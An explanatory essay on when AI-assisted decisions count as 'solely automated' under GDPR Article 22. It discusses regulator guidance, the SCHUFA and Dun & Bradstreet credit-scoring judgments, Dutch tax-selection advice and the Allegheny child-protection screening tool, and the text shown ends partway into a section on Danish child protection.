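# AI-assisted decisions and the "solely automated" threshold in data protection law

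## What the law protects against, and where decision support falls

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. In the European Union, the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Most of it covers how organisations collect data, what they use it for and how long they keep it, but Article 22 restricts important decisions that software makes about people on its own. Many AI systems, however, produce a score, ranking, flag or recommendation, and a person then decides.

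Suppose two people apply to the same council for housing benefit. For the first, a program processes the application, predicts a high risk of fraud and sends a refusal without anyone at the council opening the file. For the second, the program produces the same score, but an official sees it, looks through the application and refuses it. Both applicants lose the same money, quite possibly for the same reason. The first can rely on Article 22 because the decision was solely automated, meaning it had no meaningful human involvement. The second cannot, because the decision was AI-assisted, meaning a person made it after seeing the output of a decision-support system. There was a human in the loop, someone who had to act before the output could take effect.

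### The wording of Article 22

The first paragraph sets out what the law's protections cover. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, it gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that "produces legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

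The most detailed official reading is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was an advisory body of the EU's national data protection regulators, and it revised the guidelines in February 2018, shortly before the European Data Protection Board replaced it. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Working Party interpreted it as a prohibition, which binds the council whether or not the applicant complains.

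Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. This matters because a statistical model normally produces an estimate, which a person or another system then turns into a refusal. In *Minding the machine*, an early analysis of the rule that Article 22 replaced, Bygrave (2000) argued for a broad reading, under which an output called "advice" can still be a decision if it binds its maker to some degree. The EU's Court of Justice moved partway towards this reading in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

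The decision must also have a legal effect, meaning that it changes a person's legal position, or a similarly significant effect. Denying housing benefit clearly qualifies, since the Article 29 Working Party lists the denial of child or housing benefit as a legal effect, along with the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of citizenship. Its examples of decisions with similarly significant effects include those on credit, health services, jobs and university places. The Working Party thinks most targeted advertising has no such effect, but repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might.

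Most of the argument about Article 22 concerns the phrase "based solely on automated processing", which comes between those two conditions. In its plainest sense, the phrase means that no human takes part in the decision.

A decision that meets all the conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data and is legally responsible for it), authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly, so a controller cannot use the contract exception if it has a less intrusive way of reaching the same goal. But the Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to make the first selection. The council in the example has no contract with its applicants, and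 consent is hardly free if people must give it to get their rent paid, so the council would need a statute that authorises the decision.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, and the Working Party expects the same minimum there. It also expects the reviewer to have the power to change the outcome and to consider everything relevant, including whatever the person has added. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. The article itself does not, and because recitals are not binding in the way articles are, lawyers have disagreed since 2016 about whether the GDPR contains a "right to an explanation".

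### Where "solely" came from

The GDPR rule's direct predecessor is Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, which the European Union (1995) adopted to bring national laws into line. Bygrave traces the idea further back, to the French data protection statute of 1978. Article 15 already used the word "solely". It covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct, and it had exceptions for contracts and statutes but none for consent. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) reports that some member states treated it as a ban and others as a right to challenge a decision and ask for a human. Hardly anyone litigated it under either reading.

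The European Commission, which proposed the Directive, gave two reasons for the provision, and Bygrave quotes both. The first was that people should have some influence over decisions that matter to them, and they lose it when a powerful institution judges them on their "data shadow" alone. The second was that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate responsibility.

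That second worry fits the second housing applicant much better than the first, because when software decides alone, no human is there to give its output too much weight. Psychologists now use the term automation bias for people's tendency to follow a system's output even when other information contradicts it. So one of the two original reasons for the rule was a fear about AI-assisted decisions, yet the condition the drafters set for applying the rule excludes most of those decisions.

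Most decision support falls outside the rule, but perhaps not all of it. Bygrave pointed out that if "solely" were read literally, no decision would ever qualify, since humans write every program. He proposed a relative reading, under which a decision counts as solely automated if no person actively exercises any real influence on its outcome, even if it is formally issued in someone's name. On that reading, the rule still applies when an official leaves the decision entirely to the system, but not when the official actively exercises some real influence over it.

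### When a human counts

The regulators took much the same view in 2017. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a decision is not solely automated if a system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding. The same is true of a mortgage decision in which the bank considers a credit score and its staff then make a meaningful assessment of their own.

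But a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision remains solely automated. Meaningful human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

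Token gestures do not count as human involvement because the safeguards exist for cases where nobody has thought about the applicant's case. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal has not thought about it either, and if the click were enough, any controller could avoid Article 22 by paying a junior employee to do it.

At the council, the official's presence does not by itself determine whether Article 22 applies. If the rules forbid officials to depart from the score, or the screen shows only the score, the second applicant is in the same legal position as the first. If the official reads the claim, weighs the rent and the income, and on that basis agrees with the score, the decision is AI-assisted and Article 22 does not apply.

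The test is sensible but leaves much open. The Working Party gives no figure for how often a reviewer must depart from the system's recommendation, and it is hard to see how it could have, because an official who agrees with the score in 98 cases out of 100 may be careless, or the score may be good. The guidelines also set no limit on how much the score may count. The reviewer must look at other factors, but a reviewer who does so and then follows the score nearly every time has arguably met the requirement. Edwards and Veale had seen the guidelines by the time of their 2018 article and still thought the degree of human input that Article 22 demands "unclear and untested".

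It can also be hard for an applicant to prove that a decision was solely automated. The Working Party recommends that the controller record how far humans take part in the decision, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a planned use of data and the measures against them. The GDPR does not oblige the controller to publish that assessment, so the applicant may see only a letter with an official's name at the bottom.

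### Above and below the threshold

The GDPR still protects the second applicant, because many of its duties apply to every use of personal data, whether a person or a machine takes the decision. The table compares the two positions.

| | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | AI-assisted decision with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Unlawful without a contractual need, an authorising law or explicit consent | Lawful on any of the six bases in Article 6 |
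| Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, a right to contest | Yes, or suitable safeguards in the authorising law | No |
| Notice that automated decision-making exists, with its logic and likely consequences (Articles 13 to 15) | Yes | Not clearly |
| Use of health, ethnicity and other sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | On any of the ten grounds in Article 9 |
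| Fairness, transparency, accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Access to one's data and score, correction of errors | Yes | Yes |
| Right to object | Depends on the legal basis | Depends on the legal basis |
| Impact assessment | Yes, for systematic and extensive evaluation of people | Yes, for systematic and extensive evaluation of people |

The third row reads "not clearly" because the drafting is awkward. Controllers must disclose the existence of automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22" and, "at least in those cases", meaningful information about the logic involved. "At least" might mean that the duty also covers other decisions. Edwards and Veale lean towards the view that the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR is not subject to some of Article 22's limits, but they concede that the text is uncertain. The Article 29 Working Party is more cautious. It calls providing this information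 good practice for decisions below the threshold, and insists only on the controller's general duties to make clear that it is profiling people and that it will base a decision on the profile.

Some of the rights that apply below the "solely automated" threshold are stronger than they look. People can access the data that went into a profile, information about the profile, and the category in which the controller has placed them. They can have errors corrected in both the input and the score. Where the controller relies on a public task or on its own legitimate interests, people can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. Under the 1995 Directive, the individual had to show compelling grounds for the objection.

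The impact assessment in the table can be required for decision support. Article 35(3)(a) requires one for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is "based on automated processing" and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This wording is nearly the same as Article 22's but omits "solely", and the Working Party concludes that it covers decisions that are not wholly automated. In the same statute, then, the legislators used a broader trigger for a duty that the controller performs internally and in advance, and a narrower one for the rights that an individual can invoke afterwards.

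### The case against "solely"

Edwards and Veale made the best-known criticism of the threshold in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) and restated it more briefly the following year. They argue that machine-learning systems that significantly affect people's lives are usually decision support, and that in many fields full automation seems either inappropriate or a long way off. They add that the human's part in such systems is often nominal, partly because of automation bias, and that even nominal involvement may be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. On this argument, the rule misses many of the cases that made people want protection from algorithms, which Edwards and Veale call the "war stories".

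Their main example is the investigation that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 into risk scores in American criminal courts. ProPublica reported racial bias in the scores. But judges took the decisions, and the scores were "at least nominally advisory", so a European rule about solely automated decisions would not have touched them. (Strictly, the GDPR does not cover criminal justice. A companion directive does, and its equivalent rule also contains the word "solely", so the point survives the correction.)

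The premise about practice is plausible, but it describes 2017, and Edwards and Veale support it with examples and British government guidance recommending human oversight, not with a count of systems. The premise about nominal involvement is weaker than when they first wrote it, because regulators were still consulting on the question then. If the Working Party is right, purely nominal involvement does not remove the protection, at least on paper. The argument still holds where an official really does consider the file but gives the score far too much weight, because Article 22 does not cover that decision. It also holds where the review is a sham but nobody outside the organisation can show it, because such decisions tend to escape Article 22 in practice.

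For some war stories, the obstacle is a requirement other than "solely". Edwards and Veale also discuss Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google advertisements, which found that searches for names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. On one of the two websites in the study, the difference was 25%. The selection seems to have been fully automatic. The difficulty is whether a single advertisement significantly affects an individual, and replacing "solely" with a wider word would not resolve it.

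The main reply to Edwards and Veale is that Article 22 was never meant to provide all the protection. The Working Party's guidelines devote a full chapter to duties that apply to all profiling, whether or not a human makes the decision. The second housing applicant can obtain the score, correct the data behind it, object to its use if the council relies on its public task, and complain to a regulator if the council has used the score unfairly. The narrow trigger also has some merit in itself, because the central safeguard in Article 22 is access to a human, which the second applicant has already had.

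Edwards and Veale partly agree. They doubt that individual rights do much good, because few people use even the ordinary right of access, and because bias often becomes visible only when someone looks at everyone a system has judged. They put more hope in impact assessments and in duties about how organisations design systems, which apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. But they consider France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 an improvement, because its right to an explanation extends to decision support.

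However, none of these general duties entitles the second applicant to have anybody look at the refusal again. The right to correct errors helps if the council has the wrong income on file, but it does little against a score that is statistically sound and wrong about this person. The Working Party gives the example of a patient whom a surgery's computer places in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The label is not inaccurate even if the patient never falls ill, but the patient can add a supplementary statement. Similarly, an objection applies to the processing of data, so it may stop the council from using the score in future without reopening the refusal.

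Having an official read the score before a decision is a weaker substitute for human review under Article 22 than it seems. The reviewer hears the applicant's response to the decision, whereas the official may have heard nothing from the applicant beyond the form.

Other law sometimes protects people when a decision is not solely automated. People can often appeal against a public body's refusal of a benefit under ordinary administrative law, which is why Bygrave expected the 1995 rule to matter more in the private sector. Rejected borrowers and job applicants often have no such appeal, so it can matter a great deal to them whether the decision counts as solely automated.

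The threshold matters to the controller too. A council or a bank that wants to automate fully has to find an exception, build a channel for challenges and explain the system's logic. If it adds a person to the process, it has to do none of this. The Article 29 Working Party says that a controller that cannot rely on consent, a contract or a law should not automate fully, but can keep its profiling model if it significantly increases the level of human intervention. In itself, this is how the rule was meant to work, since its purpose was to bring people back into decisions.

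Employing an official with the time, information and authority to disagree with the software uses up much of the saving that made the software attractive. An official who approves two hundred files a day costs far less, and from outside the two look alike. Even a controller that is not acting in bad faith will drift, to save money, towards the least human involvement it thinks a regulator would accept. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, whom Edwards and Veale quote, called the 1995 version of the right "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented". Article 22 kept the word "solely", which had made that version easy to circumvent.

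## Credit scores: the SCHUFA judgment and the step before the decision

A decision can also escape Article 22 when one organisation calculates a score by machine and says that it decides nothing itself, while another uses the score and says that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in Case C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, noted that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

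### The refused loan

SCHUFA gives businesses information on whether people, mostly consumers, are likely to pay. Its score is the probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the contractual decisions.

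OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The lender was not a party to the case, but a lender in its position could make the opposite argument to SCHUFA's, that the decision was a human one because its staff had considered the score among other things.

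If both arguments succeeded, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but argued that it made no automated decision and so did not have to explain the logic to her. The lender made the decision but did not know how the score worked.

### The Court's reasoning

The CJEU took the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

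Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the recital's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court concluded that the concept of a decision is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The Court then dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph. It found the condition met because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated. This step has the greatest effect, because it no longer mattered for this condition whether anyone at the bank had read the application. The Court had already treated the calculation of the score as the decision, and no person takes part in that calculation.

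The bank's conduct became relevant again under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU relied on that finding to hold that the score itself significantly affects the applicant. It formally ruled that calculating such a score is automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

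The Court supported this reading with the purpose of the rule. If the score were only a preparatory act, organisations could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work, leaving a gap in protection for people in OQ's position. The agency would not have to tell them about the logic behind the score, and the lender generally could not. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, also argues that SCHUFA was better placed than the lender to supply meaningful information under the right of access.

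The judgment also confirmed the Article 29 Working Party's view that Article 22 is a prohibition, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the only provision of German law that could authorise the scoring, but it seriously doubted even that, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court and did not examine whether an agency could rely on the contract exception instead. An agency might argue that the loan agreement with the bank is enough, because Article 22 refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller".

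A serious objection to reading "decision" so widely is that it seems to make "solely" superfluous. Almost any software output is solely automated if one looks at it before a person has acted on it, and courts normally assume that each word in a statute has some effect. Davis and Schwemer (2023) acknowledged this apparent redundancy in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, published some months before the judgment, but still favoured a wide reading. They thought it absurd that a controller could escape the rule by putting a human somewhere in the process, even one whose involvement made no difference in practice.

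"Draws strongly" partly answers the objection, because it makes the human's role relevant to whether the score has a significant effect. If a lender gives a score little weight, the score has no significant effect of its own and stays outside Article 22. But the Working Party's test concentrates on what the reviewer does, while the CJEU looked at how closely the outcome follows the score. If a careful official agrees with the score in 98 cases out of 100, the official's decisions are AI-assisted under the guidelines. On the Court's reasoning, the score may still be a solely automated decision, because it counts as a separate decision from the official's.

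### Decisions with several stages

Two years before the judgment, Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications that arise when a decision passes through several stages, some automated and some manual. They doubted that courts or regulators could reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases. The examples below are simplified.

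When software grades a prospective tenant as high risk, a letting agent recommends refusal and the landlord signs the letter, any of the three acts might be "the decision". This is the complication that the SCHUFA judgment addresses most directly, since the grade can itself be a decision if the agent and landlord draw strongly on it.

Automation may also be selective. For example, a travel insurer's staff might assess nine claims in ten by hand, while software rejects the remaining tenth, which it rates as probable fraud. Human input is adequate across all claims taken together, but the people who most need it get none. The CJEU did not discuss selective automation, but it relied on what happens to applicants with insufficient scores rather than to all applicants, which suggests that one should look at the subgroup.

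It is also unclear whether a decision must actually affect a person significantly or whether it is enough that it could. If a bank's fraud software screens every customer's payments and freezes the account of one customer in ten thousand, the other 9,999 may also have been subject to a significant decision. OQ's case did not raise this question because she had been refused a loan.

An automated step can rule out outcomes before a person becomes involved. For example, an insurer's software might remove seven of ten policies from a customer's options before an adviser carefully helps the customer choose among the remaining three. The broad meaning of "decision" could cover this removal, but the customer would still have to show that losing the seven policies was significant.

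The last complication is that focusing on the final step obscures the importance of earlier ones. For example, a recruiter may read every application, but in an order set by software, so the top few shape the recruiter's idea of a good candidate. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this was perhaps the most significant of the five complications, because earlier automated steps shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees. The SCHUFA judgment does extend to earlier steps, but only where someone draws strongly on their output, so it does not cover an influence that is real but moderate.

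### A lender with a middle band

Suppose a lender buys scores from an agency, on a scale from 0 to 100, and receives 1,000 applications. It normally refuses anyone who scores below 40, lends automatically to anyone above 60, and has an underwriter review the rest.

| Score | Applicants | Who looks at the file | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 200 | An employee, briefly | 196 | 98% |
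| 40 to 60 | 300 | An underwriter, in full | 150 | 50% |
| Above 60 | 500 | Nobody | 0 | 0% |

For the 200 people at the bottom, the facts closely match the Wiesbaden court's finding. The agency's calculation is a solely automated decision about them, regardless of what the employee did. If the employee's glance was only a formality, the lender's refusal is a second solely automated decision. The four who got a loan are harder to classify, because their scores could also have led to a refusal but did not.

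The 300 applicants in the middle are probably outside Article 22, because the underwriter reads their payslips and bank statements and lends to half of them. But the 50% refusal rate does not prove that the underwriter judges independently. If the underwriter refuses everyone who scored 40 to 49 and accepts everyone who scored 50 or more, the manual review only adds a second score cut-off.

The top 500 applicants were also subject to a solely automated decision, in their case made by the lender itself. A loan contract changes their legal position, and Article 22 does not require that change to be unfavourable. The lender can probably rely on the contract exception or on consent, and few borrowers will complain about being approved.

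The lender refused 346 people, and an underwriter studied the file in 150 of those cases (43%). The lender could truthfully report that more than four in ten refusals followed a full manual review, but that figure combines all refusals and would hide what happens at scores below 40.

A second lender might buy the same scores but refuse nearly everyone below 60. If an applicant has a score of 55, an underwriter at the first lender would review the application, while the second lender would almost certainly refuse it. Although the agency does the same calculation for both, under the Court's test it makes a solely automated decision when it sends the score to the second lender, but perhaps not when it sends it to the first. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know.

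### How strong, who proves it, and one organisation

The CJEU gave no figure for "strongly". It used three expressions for the weight of the score: the lender "draws strongly" on it, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", and the score plays "a determining role". A refusal rate of 98% for low scores satisfies all three. A rate of 75% arguably satisfies the first but clearly not the second. Only "draws strongly" appears in the formal answer, so a claimant can argue that the other two just describe the facts in OQ's case, while an agency can argue that they define what the Court meant.

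The Court did not have to decide who must prove how strongly a lender relies on a score. In this kind of procedure, the national court finds the facts and the CJEU interprets the law, so the CJEU accepted the finding that refusals were almost automatic. An applicant has only one refusal letter, while the figures that would reveal a pattern are in the lender's files. A regulator that can demand those files is in a much better position. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its basic principles. One could argue that a controller who says Article 22 does not apply must therefore produce the figures, but the judgment does not say so.

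It is also uncertain whether the ruling applies when the same organisation calculates the score and takes the decision. Part of the Court's reasoning depends on three parties being involved, because the gap in protection arises when the agency has the information and the lender takes the decision. The gap is smaller within one organisation. For example, a council that scores its own benefit applicants holds both the score and the method, and cannot say that another organisation made the decision.

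The rest of the reasoning applies fairly well to in-house scoring. The wide meaning of "decision" does not depend on who calculates the score, and a claimant whose outcome follows a score almost automatically is no better off because the scorer and the decision-maker have the same employer. It would also be odd if a bank could avoid the ruling by building its own scoring model. Austrian courts have considered the judgment in a dispute about scores that the public employment service calculates for its own caseworkers.

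*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) applies SCHUFA to another kind of human oversight, which the AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on AI systems, requires for some systems. It argues that even if a system's supplier and user meet the Act's oversight requirements and make the responsible staff aware of automation bias, the result can still be an automated decision under Article 22. This is because the requirements concern how the organisations design the oversight, which does not determine what happens in an actual decision.

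### The Dutch advice on tax checks

The most detailed application of the judgment to a single organisation comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The Dutch Tax Administration runs every income tax return through automated selection rules. Software issues the tax assessment unless the return triggers a rule, in which case it can go to an official for a manual check. The junior finance minister asked the authority what Article 22 means for this process, and it replied in October 2024 with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*.

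It read "decision" at least as widely as the CJEU had. Any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual counts, including both selecting a return for a check and leaving it alone. Many of the rules also amount to profiling, because they apply general assumptions to individuals, for instance that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. Software that marks 1% of cases as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

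On this view, nearly everything depends on whether the effect is significant. The authority thinks that an ordinary check normally has no significant effect, even if it takes time, delays the assessment or extends to a full audit of a business's books. A higher chance that the tax office will notice a mistake is not normally a significant effect either. The effect would be significant if selection automatically led to an unannounced home visit, if being selected one year led to selection in the following years, or if the tax office stored the risk label or shared it with other agencies. A substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations can also be a significant effect in itself when it repeatedly falls on the same groups or individuals.

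The authority also addresses potential effects, which the SCHUFA judgment had left open. In its view, it is enough that a decision of that kind can significantly affect people, even if it did not do so in the particular case. It based this view on Dutch appeal rulings about drivers for ride-hailing platforms.

When a tax return passes without a check, the taxpayer receives a solely automated decision with a legal effect, the tax bill. The authority considers this lawful. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that are not based on profiling, and the amount due depends on the declared figures, not the risk profile. General administrative law supplies the safeguards. If an official checks the return, the assessment is normally outside Article 22, because the official finds out whether the assumption that led to the return's selection is true of this taxpayer.

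That conclusion holds only if the official knows how the selection rule works and how it influences the outcome. If officials see a flag but do not know what produced it, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not accept that their involvement is meaningful. It also wants public bodies to investigate the risk of discrimination before they use a selection tool and periodically afterwards. It wants them to tell people about the selection, at the latest when those people receive the final decision. Where nobody can properly test the criteria, as with the weights in a neural network, it says that a public body cannot use the rule, because the people selected might be unable to show a court that the rule discriminates.

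This is a workable compromise, and a tax office would understandably want one. If every selection for a check fell under Article 22, the law would restrict a process meant to bring a human in. But the protection now depends on what counts as "significant", which the authority says can only be assessed case by case. Its advice also only interprets the law and makes no finding about the tax office, which it had not investigated.

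In August 2025 the authority followed up with a letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), in which it urgently asked the Tax Administration for a plan to test its selection tools against the requirements in the advice. The plan was due by December 1 of that year. The Dutch government has defended the advice, and in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, it rejected the suggestion that the authority had been more lenient than the CJEU. But in answers to parliamentary questions, also published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), ministers conceded that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

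### What a scoring firm has to explain

OQ had asked how SCHUFA calculated her score and received a broad outline. In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Case C-203/22), the CJEU addressed how much a scoring firm must disclose.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court held, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequate reasons why it could not. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the next court did not know what the firm had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

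According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see which of their data it used, and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not use it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, CK might learn that two more years at the same address would have been enough to get the contract.

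This is much more than SCHUFA had offered OQ. A general account of how scoring works would not tell her which entries had lowered her score, so she could hardly tell whether the ones she disputed had mattered. The Court ties the explanation to the use of a person's data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile", in a passage quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

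A firm can also no longer withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the part it considers secret to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU added that national law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The ruling makes the explanation more useful, but it interprets a right of access that refers to automated decision-making under Article 22. In the example of the 1,000 loan applicants, it clearly helps those who scored below 40. The position of applicants in the middle band, whose files an underwriter read, is as uncertain as before.

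### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU has closed much of that gap for borrowers with the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225. It requires lenders to assess, before lending, whether a consumer can repay. Article 18 gives the consumer a right to human intervention whenever that assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is not solely automated. The EU adopted the directive in October 2023, several weeks before the SCHUFA judgment. Member states had until November 20, 2025 to write it into national law, and the national rules apply from November 20, 2026.

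The right lets consumers obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also put their own point of view to the lender and ask it to review both the assessment and the loan decision. If the loans fall under the directive, all 1,000 applicants in the example have these rights, including the 150 whom the underwriter refused. Applicants do not have to show how heavily the lender relied on the score, so the dispute about "strongly" does not affect these rights.

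The directive does not prohibit automated assessment, whereas Article 22 does unless an exception applies. It also lets the lender reach the same result on review, and the reviewer may be looking at the same score. A lender that buys its scores may only partly know the logic of the assessment it must explain. It will need the agency's help, and lenders may have to write that into their contracts.

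The wider trigger applies only to consumer credit. The directive generally does not cover loans above €100,000 or agreements for a continuing service that the customer pays for in instalments as it is provided. It therefore probably does not cover an ordinary mobile phone contract like the one CK wanted, and a customer in her position still has to rely on Article 22.

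## Child-protection risk scores: how a score enters the decision to investigate

Some child-protection services now use a risk score to help staff choose which reports to investigate. Unlike a loan applicant, a family reported by a teacher or neighbour has not asked for a decision, and it may never hear of the report if staff decide not to investigate. The best-documented tool is American, so the GDPR does not cover it, but its design is a good test of the wording of Article 22. The GDPR does apply to similar tools that several European authorities have tried to build.

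### One report, from the call to the score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate any report of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, staff decide whether to investigate the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The tool affects screening only for these other reports, which include neglect, truancy and substance use by parents, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Staff screened out 52% of these reports from April 2010 to May 2016, before the county adopted the tool, according to the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

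Suppose a teacher calls to say that a nine-year-old boy keeps missing school and that his mother has twice smelled of alcohol when she collected him. He has a two-year-old sister. As the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the process, a call screener checks the details with the teacher and against official records, and adds anyone else in the household. The screener then looks up all the names in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public agencies, and runs the tool. The tool returns a score from 1 to 20.

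Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the tool's second version. It drew on child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, and on the allegations in the report itself. The developers started with 451 variables for each child and cut them to 126 using LASSO, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They trained the model to predict whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years.

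The score ranks a child's predicted risk of removal and is not a probability. The developers set each number on the scale to cover 5% of the children in past reports, and a child with a 20 is among the 5% with the highest predicted risk. A report takes the highest score of any child in it, so if the boy scores 12 and his sister 18, the teacher's call counts as an 18. A large family therefore has more chances of a high score, although siblings share much of the same data. This helps explain why 24% of reports fell into the high-risk category in 2019, even though scores of 18 to 20 covered 15% of children by design.

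Under the rules in force in April 2024, if the score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the software sets the default decision to screen in. If the score is 12 or less and the household has no child under seven, the screener sees a low-risk label, and the default is to screen out. In all other cases the screener sees the score, and there is no default.

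A supervisor can override either default, and the department reports that supervisors do so regularly. In the 2019 version, a supervisor who wanted to screen out a high-risk report had to justify it in writing. The low-risk default is now broader than in 2019, when it applied only to reports that scored below 11 and in which every child was at least 12, about 4% of all reports.

Once staff decide to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it cannot directly influence a decision to remove a child. This sensible precaution limits the tool's influence to the decision whether to investigate, which staff make more than 80 times a day.

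### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts removal. Because much abuse goes undetected, no public register records which children have been harmed, so the developers used removal as a measurable proxy.

A child is removed only after someone reports the family, staff investigate, and a judge orders the removal. The data therefore count a child whom investigators wrongly leave at home as low risk, and a child whom a judge wrongly removes as high risk. As a result, the score partly predicts how the authorities will treat a family. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept this concern as valid. They had already dropped a second outcome, whether anyone would report the family again, partly because custody disputes produce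 repeated calls and partly because Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage.

Public records also contain more about some families than others. Parents who pay privately for therapy or addiction treatment leave fewer records in a county database than parents who use public services. The writer Virginia Eubanks studied an early version of the tool for a 2018 book. She found that a quarter of its variables were direct measures of poverty, according to *Predictive Analytics and Child Welfare* (Redden, 2020). The 2019 version dropped benefit records only because the records had changed and no longer matched the data behind the first version.

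The developers tested the proxy against the records of Pittsburgh's main children's hospital. After a high-risk report, the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times the odds after other reports, so the score carries some information about harm. But the ratio was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children, so the high-risk label was a weaker sign of later injury for Black children.

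The developers also tested whether the score was linked to cancer, which a good measure of maltreatment should not predict. They found no clear link for children overall, but for non-Black children the odds ratio was 1.68, with a confidence interval entirely above 1. The score may therefore also reflect broader factors, such as a family's health or how often it uses hospitals.

The model predicts removal itself moderately well. Given a randomly chosen child who was later removed and another who was not, the 2019 version scores the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to help sort a queue of calls, but many families will still have misleading scores.

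### Gladsaxe's points

Danish municipalities must assess every notification of concern about a child within 24 hours. *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, by Ratner and Schrøder, reports that notifications rose from 97,288 in 2015 to 138,099 in 2021. The paper draws on interviews with people involved in all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for this work.

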